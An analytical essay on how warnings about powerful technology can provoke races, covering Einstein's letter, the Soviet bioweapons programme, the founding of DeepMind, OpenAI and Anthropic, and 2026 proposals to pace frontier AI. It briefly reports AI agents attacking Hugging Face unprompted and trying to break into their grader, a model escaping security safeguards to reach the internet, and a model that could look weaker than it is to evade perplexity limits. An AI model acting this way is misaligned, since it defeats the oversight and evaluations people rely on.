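Sachs received the final draft in mid-August, but war broke out in Europe and he could not see Roosevelt until October 11. He gave the president his own summary, which covered power stations and medicine before bombs. Roosevelt replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." Sachs agreed, and Roosevelt told an aide that the matter required action. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* describes Roosevelt as slower to persuade, noncommittal and worried about money until Sachs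 returned for breakfast the next morning.

Very little money followed. Roosevelt set up a committee, which met on October 21 and soon recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University. According to the Department of Energy, the committee still wanted to go only a step or two at a time that April, despite Sachs and Szilard's enthusiasm.

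The decisive push came from Britain two years later. Britain's MAUD committee had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought, and the physicist Mark Oliphant travelled to the United States to make sure they understood. His message reached Vannevar Bush, who took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941, without waiting for an American committee to finish checking them. Roosevelt gave him a tentative go-ahead, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

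The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the bomb would have come much later without Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and by early 1941 the committee he set up in response to the letter had failed to convince the leading science administrators that a bomb was worth trying to build. The Nuclear Museum has no doubt that the letter was vital, but Wellerstein's view fits the record better. Military interest in fission also arose in other countries without a letter from Einstein. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that in April 1939 Germany held a secret meeting on military uses of fission, Japan began a study of fission weapons, and British physicists urged their government to secure uranium.

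The American government added to the letter's reputation by inserting copies into many early printings of its official history of the bomb. Wellerstein thinks officials wanted the public to see that even a famous pacifist had thought the bomb necessary. Einstein probably deserves little credit or blame for the bomb.

Einstein asked for research and got it, so in the strict sense his letter did not backfire. But he asked because of a German project that never got far. *When bad history meets bad journalism* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that the scientists who lobbied for the bomb sincerely believed they were in a race, and that an American intelligence mission did not report otherwise until late 1944. The Americans kept building the bomb after that report. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

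Another of Szilard's efforts came closer to backfiring. From spring 1939 he asked physicists to stop publishing their findings on fission, and some journals eventually agreed to hold papers back. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that the *Physical Review* was printing fewer papers on the subject. They took this as confirmation that atomic weapons were possible and pressed Moscow harder to take them seriously. Kurchatov had already told his government about the military uses of fission in 1939, so the silence strengthened an existing campaign.

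### Ovchinnikov and Brezhnev

In the early 1970s, the Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov deliberately used the fear of a rival. He was a Communist Party member, a full member of the Academy of Sciences, and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Western biologists were learning to move genes between organisms, and Soviet biology was far behind. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) argues that Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up and saw that promising weapons was the quickest way to get it.

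In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum saying that national defence required biological weapons made with the new techniques. He modelled it on an earlier memorandum to Stalin about nuclear weapons. He could also say that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. People attribute to him the remark that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas doesn't know whether he said it.

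Brezhnev left most military questions to the Ministry of Defence, so winning him over was not enough. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, also had to agree. In the late 1960s Smirnov was defending his programme against officers who thought that it had produced little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 may have helped those officers, since one of his reasons was that the weapons had little military use. Ovchinnikov's proposal gave Smirnov something new to offer.

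According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee approved an expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were helping to finish a treaty that would ban it. The Soviet Union signed that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, on April 10, 1972. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were plants for wartime use, which together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

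The evidence that the programme existed is very strong. Defectors described it, Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, and Politburo papers from 1986 onwards discuss it. The evidence for Ovchinnikov's part is weaker. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for their history of the programme. Nearly all the scientists named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind it, but none had the clearance to know what the leadership discussed. The account of the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector, who never read it and heard about it from friends in the Academy. The present director of Ovchinnikov's old institute also credits him with convincing the country's leaders, though he says the subject was "biosecurity". The government's own papers from the time of the decision are still secret.

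Soviet leaders' beliefs about the United States are even harder to establish. After November 1969, American agents used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The Bangor Daily News (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their book that this might have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax work. In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty, because the officials he interviewed gave him no reason to think it had and the later party papers never mention it. Both could be true, since the false report could have expanded the anthrax work without causing the whole programme.

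This was a successful pitch, not a backfire, because Ovchinnikov was not trying to restrain anyone. But it illustrates the risk of counter-lobbying. A scientist who wants funding can take the alarming part of a safety advocate's argument, point to a rival, and present it to the same leader as a reason to spend.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Some of the people most worried about AI also helped to start the companies that build it. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist, and two colleagues wanted money to build a machine that could do anything the brain could do, but hardly any investors were interested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about the dangers of such machines, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year and used Thiel's love of chess to start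 the conversation. Thiel's firm invested £1.4 million and became the first major investor in their company, DeepMind.

About two years later Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at SpaceX. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. Musk had not considered that danger. The remark soon led him to become another investor in DeepMind, so that he could be closer to the people building the technology.

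Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the worry a much larger audience. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be impossible to control. He also warned that a race between developers would make them less careful, and recommended that they cooperate. Musk publicly praised the book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman also recommended it, in an early 2015 essay that described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

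Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since made public emails between him and Altman. On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation, according to Tom's Hardware. Later that year Altman proposed a small team with five people in charge, including himself and Musk, and Musk agreed to the whole plan (summarised in The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*). Another exhibit, listed by The Tech Emails, gives the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for individual empowerment.

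Altman had accepted that AI was dangerous, but he had also decided that it was coming anyway, so the question was who should build it first. In terms of the algebra, he thought r was close to 1 and expected to do less damage than Google.

Musk gave a more personal explanation in court in April 2026, saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Fortune, 2026). Page, then head of Google, had used the word for someone who prefers humans to digital life. Metz and colleagues place that quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Altman had made his proposal about two months earlier, so the quarrel may have made Musk keener but was not the origin of the idea.

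Musk had motives besides fear. Google's purchase of DeepMind had ended his stake in the company, which made him unhappy. OpenAI says he later demanded majority ownership and full control, and left when he did not get them. Musk said he left because Tesla was also developing AI. According to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), he had given OpenAI about $38 million, and in 2023 he founded a rival, xAI. A jury rejected his suit against OpenAI in May 2026.

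The pattern had also repeated inside OpenAI. Dario Amodei and other researchers thought a deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. After failing to persuade the board to remove Altman, they left and founded Anthropic in 2021. By 2023, four companies at or near the frontier had founders who had warned about an AI catastrophe, and three of them (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) were started partly out of distrust of the people already building AI.

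### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that applied the argument to countries. He thought AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then make a decade's progress in a year or less, and the resulting superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He also thought the companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could take the lead by stealing them. He concluded that the United States must keep a clear lead, and he expected the government to take charge of developing superintelligence.

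Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to controlling systems smarter than people, and he treated the danger as one more reason for the United States to be ahead. He thought a comfortable lead would let it spend some months on safety at the critical moment and offer China a deal from a position of strength.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on whether China is racing and on how China would respond to an American sprint. Critics replied in early 2025 that there was little sign of an urgent state-led Chinese effort and some sign that Beijing was open to cooperation. Aschenbrenner could answer that China would start racing once it understood the stakes, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. But an American crash programme would be the fastest way to make China understand them. A lead of a few months also helps safety only if the leading country uses that time for safety work, and the same fear of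 China is a reason not to.

Nobody has shown that the essays changed a particular decision. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence. The essays may have contributed to that recommendation, but the US government had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the companies were already competing hard.

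### Would the companies have appeared anyway?

Yudkowsky's introduction and Bostrom's book matter less if somebody else would have built the same companies. Large firms were already bidding for AI talent by the end of 2012. Google paid $44 million for the University of Toronto researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, after an auction that included Baidu and Microsoft. Google would have pursued AI without DeepMind, and Altman might have started a laboratory without Musk.

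This argument is stronger for 2015 than for 2010. When Hassabis met Thiel in 2010, funding for general AI was very scarce, so one introduction could matter. Still, Hassabis had planned his approach for a year and might have reached Thiel another way. Other investors came later, including Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who funds research on AI risk. Tallinn explains in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

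OpenAI probably made some AI developments happen sooner by adding competition, even if other companies could have produced them without it. Metz and colleagues describe Google hurrying to release its own chatbot after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Founders also argue that it is better for worried people to run these companies than for careless people to. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, saw no contradiction between building AI and worrying about it, since the goal was to reduce the harms and keep the benefits. When the founders sold the company to Google, their concern led them to insist that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any general AI. They turned down a higher offer from Facebook, which refused those conditions. Some founders who worry about risk have since slowed down a little. Amodei, for example, announced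 in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay training its next model.

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought that was the best way to keep the technology safe. He gave up that independence when the price of talent rose. Competition, which a founder's own company adds to, can weaken the founder's good intentions.

Being careful does not justify starting a company unless the new company also displaces a careless rival or makes its rivals more careful. Suppose three careless companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Adding a fourth company with only a 5% chance raises the total to 31%, or higher if its entry makes the others hurry. If the careful company instead replaces one of the careless ones, the total falls to 23%. If it enters as a fourth but its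 example cuts the others' risk from 10% to 8% each, the total is 26%, slightly lower than without it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the persuader wanted | The feared rival | What the listener did | Probable effect of the persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Research on fission | Germany | Set up a committee with little money | Small |
| British report, 1941 | Serious work on a bomb | Germany | Gave a tentative go-ahead | Large, mostly on timing |
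| Szilard's ban on publishing | Secrecy, to slow others | Germany | Soviet physicists lobbied harder | Unknown |
| Ovchinnikov, about 1971 | Money for modern biology | United States | Approved a secret weapons programme | Perhaps large, on second-hand evidence |
| Hassabis and Thiel, 2010 | Investment | None yet | Invested £1.4 million | Perhaps large for DeepMind |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | Care and cooperation | Google | Founded OpenAI | Moderate, mixed with other motives |
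| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A guarded American lead | China | No decision that anyone can trace to it | Unknown |

Only in the cases of Szilard's ban and Bostrom's book did someone want restraint and get more speed. In the others, the persuader wanted the technology, or a lead in it, and the listener was often willing. Together, the cases are good evidence that "this is powerful and a rival may get it" persuades people, but weaker evidence that asking for a slowdown will lead to a race. Nobody has counted the warnings that led to nothing, and historians tend to write about the ones that had consequences.

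Specific news moved leaders more than general alarm did. Roosevelt responded to Einstein's warning by setting up a committee, while the British finding that a bomb was practical led to a programme within months. For AI, this suggests that demonstrating a new capability is more likely to accelerate development than talking generally about extinction. But demonstrations are also among the best ways to convince a sceptic that the danger is real.

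### Signs that a listener has heard only half

These signs come from looking back at a few cases, and nobody has tested whether they predict what a leader will do.

- The leader restates the warning as a danger from somebody else, as Roosevelt did with the Nazis and Altman did with Google.
- The leader says that nobody can stop the technology and moves straight on to who should build it.
- The follow-up questions are about money, talent and dates. A leader who has heard the second claim as well asks how anyone would know the system was safe, or what should make them stop.
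- The leader offers to invest or asks for an introduction to the people doing the work.
- The leader is confident of being the responsible one, but can't name a result that would make them halt.

An advocate who notices these signs should stop describing the technology's power and return to the request. Asking "What would have to happen for you to stop?" is an easy test, and it gives the leader a chance to think about the second claim.

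### Framing the request

If a warning doesn't include a specific request, the leader who receives it will decide how to respond. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to voluntarily halt certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms until the risks had been assessed. Most complied, and the recommendations from their meeting at Asilomar, California, the following year became the basis of official American guidelines in 1976. The request was narrow and temporary, and it specified what would end the halt. But Berg was asking fellow scientists, who had less to lose by stopping than a company head would. The halt also did nothing to stop work in the Soviet Union, where Ovchinnikov had promoted the same techniques as a way to make weapons.

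It also helps if the advocate explains why the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it. In the algebra, the danger restrains a leader only if holding back would avoid it. A leader who thinks the main danger is a rival's AI has a reason to hurry, while one who expects to lose control of their own system has a reason to wait. Meselson's work on biological weapons offers some support, since he argued that the weapons would do little for the United States and would help poorer enemies. The Soviet officers who wanted to end their own programme also thought it wasn't useful. AI is plainly useful, so an advocate can't honestly make the same argument, but can say that a system its makers can't control is not an advantage.

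Advocates should check claims about a rival before repeating them. American scientists overestimated the German bomb project for five years, and Soviet officials told their weapons scientists that the United States still had a secret programme. If a rival really is close, advocates have to say so, and should then ask for something that binds both sides. If the evidence is thin, leaving the rival out probably does little to weaken the appeal, since Schiff and Schiff's emails to state legislators drew as much interest when they covered social and ethical effects instead of competition.

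The choice of listener may matter more than the wording. The heads of frontier companies already believe that AI is powerful, so they learn little from a warning that could speed them up. The risk is greater with a rich investor who has not yet entered the field, or a defence minister who has no programme, because the power of AI will be news to them. The risk increases further if the advocate shares new details of what a model can do.

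No published experiment seems to have compared these framings, but an advocate could run a small one before an important meeting. The advocate could randomly split a group of former officials or executives in two, give each half a different version of the briefing, and ask everyone to write down the first thing they would do. If more readers of one version write that their country or company should build the technology first, the advocate should not take that version to the leader.

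## Persuading the heads of AI companies to slow down

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai did not. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about what to do could still sign it.

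Two months earlier, the non-profit Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking every AI company for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk signed it and launched xAI a few months later. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. Amodei has since said he thought a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to show how a dangerous system might behave, and compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

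By mid-2023, three of the most important company heads had publicly acknowledged the danger. Advocates still had to find out how much freedom these executives had to act on it, and persuade them to do so.

### The OpenAI board crisis

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power over a frontier company than almost anyone else outside government. As the board of a non-profit, it had a legal duty to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' interests. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who quit the same day.

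The directors who dismissed Altman had acted within their authority, but they had few allies. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the company's computing power, yet it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Many had a great deal of money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too. By Tuesday night Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

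There is little evidence that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 over safety, though people often remember it that way. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that neither safety nor the pace of development was the cause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had, among other things, given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

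The crisis shows that formal authority may not be enough to control a company. The directors had the votes, but they lost to people who could leave and take most of the company's value with them. A chief executive who wanted a long halt might face opposition from the same people, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Before asking for something large, an advocate should therefore work out which employees and investors would leave over it, and whether any of them already support it.

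### What changed in 2026

Some of those employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures when it came out on July 28, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. In his newsletter *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Clark mentions two chief executives among the signers, those of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, a smaller laboratory.

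The employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask their own employers to stop. Several explained why in comments on *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

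In January 2026, Dario Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). On September 12 he reversed himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been greatly speeding up the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of agents from a rival, OpenAI, had attacked the AI model host Hugging Face without being told to, and had tried to break into the system that was grading them.

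He proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the essay within hours. Puel describes Anthropic's commitment as the first time an AI laboratory had promised to take steps without waiting for others, and adds that the steps were modest.

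This looks like a success for persuasion, but it is hard to say who persuaded Amodei. Both of his reasons were events inside the industry, and people who worked for him were also speaking out. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned days earlier, saying that the people building these systems believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

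Amodei dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016, so he did not need convincing of the danger. He changed his mind about whether slowing down was possible and whether the extra time would be useful. He now thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. An advocate who met him in August would have wasted the meeting by explaining that AI was dangerous, but might have helped by bringing a list of safety experiments that needed a year, or a way to check what rivals were doing.

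### The November proposals

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he set out what he wanted a federal law to contain:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
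- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, after a defined procedure.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any person intervening or understanding how it does so.

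He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't want federal law to block stronger state rules in most areas, or to protect companies from lawsuits when their carelessness causes harm. He would rather block individual models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities than adopt the policy Lifland prefers, a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman published their own essay that day, proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

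### Six weeks of delay and two or three days of effect

Anthropic had already taken some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff off teams that make models more capable and onto other projects, including alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on better ones.

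Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's decision in September to delay training its most powerful models followed an incident in which, Lotz reports, an internal model got around its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

Lifland's figure of two to three days for the six-week delay comes from a simulation that the AI Futures Project maintains. It models how AI takes over more and more of AI research, which in turn produces better AI. The forecasters use it to estimate how long a policy would delay dangerous capabilities. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the simulation produces a wide range of possible delays, half of which are shorter than the median.

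The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only one training run. Its researchers can keep improving methods and running experiments with the models they already have, and the delayed model would have been only somewhat more useful. As a hypothetical example, if the new model would have made research 6% faster, a 42-day delay would set research back by about two and a half days (42 × 0.06).

A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect, because the delays add up across generations. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same simulation to estimate when superintelligence would arrive under different waits. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a much stricter measure, limiting research on more capable models to 15% of a company's computing power.

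| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion, when AI research by AI runs away | 1 year |

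All five estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its simulation, so they would share any mistake in its assumptions. Only the cap would gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, and Gould and Bostock say his waiting period would fall short of that. The table also omits some of Anthropic's aims. Better protection against theft is useful even if the next model arrives on nearly the same date, and Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is good practice for longer ones.

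### Rivals, investors and a stock-market listing

Lifland's estimate is consistent with Amodei's view that six weeks is a very substantial delay, because Amodei was measuring how much the delay would hurt Anthropic and Lifland how much it would help everyone else. A company that slows down alone takes the whole loss and gains very little, so even a company head who is convinced will usually offer only a small slowdown.

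Investors could make company heads harder to persuade, especially since Anthropic's shares began trading in November. A public company has to explain a fall in revenue to its shareholders, and its employees can see what a delay does to the value of their own shares. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay and the waiting period. That was only one morning, and the stock had fallen below its offer price the week before. Investors may have approved of the caution, or decided that six weeks would cost the company almost nothing. A year-long halt would be a far better test of how they react to a slowdown.

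Anthropic has some protection from shareholder pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it lets its directors weigh the public good against shareholders' returns, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than investors, elects most of those directors. The heads of most rival companies have less room to slow down. The companies also face pressure from Washington. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would not "stifle growth", according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development*.

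### The assurance problem

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for that company.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B both do best if both slow, but each would rather race if the other is going to race (2 instead of 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player would cooperate if it were sure the other would too. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should slow only if p is more than two-thirds.

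If racing against a rival that slows were worth 5 instead of 3, the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A good argument about risk can move a company head from that game to the assurance game, since winning a race to a system that nobody can control isn't worth much. But a private argument doesn't change p. Three company heads could each be persuaded in separate meetings and all keep racing, because none would know that the others had been persuaded. This is why Schulman cared about common knowledge, and why the public endorsements in September were useful even though they were easy to make.

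Persuading a company to slow down is harder when more companies have to slow down with it. If company A will slow only when six others do, and thinks each of them will do so with an independent probability of 0.9, the chance that all six slow is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and A should race. For slowing to be the better choice, A would need to be about 93.5% sure of each company, which would make the chance that all six slow about 67%.

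A conditional commitment removes the worst outcome for A, in which it slows while B races. A promises to slow only if B verifiably slows too. If B makes the same promise, both slow and get a payoff of 4. If B refuses, A races and gets 2, which it would have got anyway. The promise also works in the prisoner's dilemma, because B can no longer race while A holds back.

This depends on A being able to tell what B is doing. Suppose B promises but secretly cheats with probability c, and A gets 0 if B cheats. The promise is then worth 4(1 − c) to A, which beats racing only if c is below one half. If A thinks losing the race would be a disaster, worth −6 instead of 0, the promise beats racing only if c is below one fifth.

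Most of the proposals aim partly to reduce c. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step because they could verify a promise to slow down. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check. Pachocki has suggested common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such limits would help, but point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could cheat. It is surely possible, they say, to build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and such a model would score badly on ordinary text and look weaker than it was.

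Checking is one obstacle to a joint agreement, and the legal limits on coordination between companies are another.

The payoffs may also differ between companies. A joint slowdown roughly preserves their current order, which suits the leader, but a company in fifth place might get a payoff of only 1 from a joint slowdown and 2 from a race that gives it a chance to catch up. In that case, reassuring it that its rivals will slow down too won't help, and only a law or some kind of compensation would.

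### Alarm, advantage or both

Anthropic is close to the front of the AI race, so its critics suspect it wants to freeze it while it is winning. Trent calls existential risk the company's marketing department, and says "frontier" works as a moat that keeps competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is milder. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the alarm "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Amodei didn't delay Anthropic's listing, and that the September proposals all favoured the company, for example by asking the government to require tests that Anthropic already ran. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

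Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Banks have supervisors on the premises because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay evaluators at an AI company. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that would soon apply to work there, while evaluators earning the same would depend for their pay on people who had invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

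Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He now wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules, which does not favour Anthropic. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this is sometimes true, but says that at other times the company has not done the right thing or has had little choice. He also objects to the argument that Anthropic sets a good example by competing at the front, because competing there pushes rivals to go faster and, as Amodei accepts, a company can set the example from second place.

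In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted would override so much state law that passing nothing might be as good. About a month later, Amodei came out against broadly overriding state laws. Critics can take this as proof that the company changes its principles to suit the current argument, but Amodei may instead have changed his position after listening to objections. The bills that Anthropic lobbies for in 2027 should make clearer which explanation is right.

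Amodei is probably motivated by both fear of AI and Anthropic's commercial interests. He was worried about AI before Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent the fear to sell shares, but the company's interests may well affect which remedies he prefers. Anthropic is waiting 14 days while asking Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90. A company head might do this because he would wait longer if the others did, or because he mainly wants rivals to face tighter rules.

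An advocate could test this by asking Amodei to sign a conditional promise that Anthropic will wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google do the same and evaluators can check all three. By the reasoning in the payoff table, a leader who only lacks assurance that the others will wait loses almost nothing by signing, while one who wants to restrict competitors has a reason to object to the terms. Anthropic might also sign because an equal wait would protect its lead, but all three companies would still wait 60 days.

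## Persuading a president whom others are persuading too

Anthropic can wait 14 days on its own, but only a law could make its rivals wait 60 to 90 days, and the president can sign or veto that law. An advocate who reaches the president competes with ministers, generals, donors, investors and the heads of other companies, many of whom see him far more often. Convincing him once is not enough if an opponent gets the next meeting. Niels Bohr left Roosevelt in August 1944 believing that he had the president's support, but within a month Roosevelt had signed an agreement with Churchill that rejected his idea.

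Suppose, to use invented numbers, that opponents have a 30% chance of changing a president's mind in any month when he favours caution, and safety advocates have a 10% chance of changing it back in any month when he doesn't. In the long run he will favour caution a quarter of the time, since 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. That share rises to 40% if the advocates either double their own chance to 20% or halve their opponents' chance to 15%, so answering the other side's best argument can help as much as improving their own. If the advocates persuade him once and then stop, there is only a 12% chance (0.7⁶) that he still agrees six months later.

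Real presidents don't change their minds at a steady rate, and one alarming event can change every side's chances of persuading them. Some decisions are also harder to reverse than others. A president who refuses to build a weapon can change his mind the following month, but he can hardly undo a decision to build it once the weapon exists. Advocates of restraint therefore have to persuade him every time the question comes up.

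### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced it on September 23. Some American physicists wanted to build a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, though nobody had a working design. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American weapons work, sent his colleagues a memorandum on October 5 asking for an intensive effort to develop it. He also asked Sidney Souers, who ran the staff of the National Security Council, whether Truman knew about the idea. By Souers's later account, Truman did not know and told Strauss to hurry.

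Truman first heard of the hydrogen bomb from someone who wanted it. The physicist Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since the war, lobbied other scientists and members of Congress. Ernest Lawrence, one of the four scientists who had advised against a demonstration in 1945, went to Washington to argue for the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman that letting the Soviet Union get the weapon first would make catastrophe almost certain.

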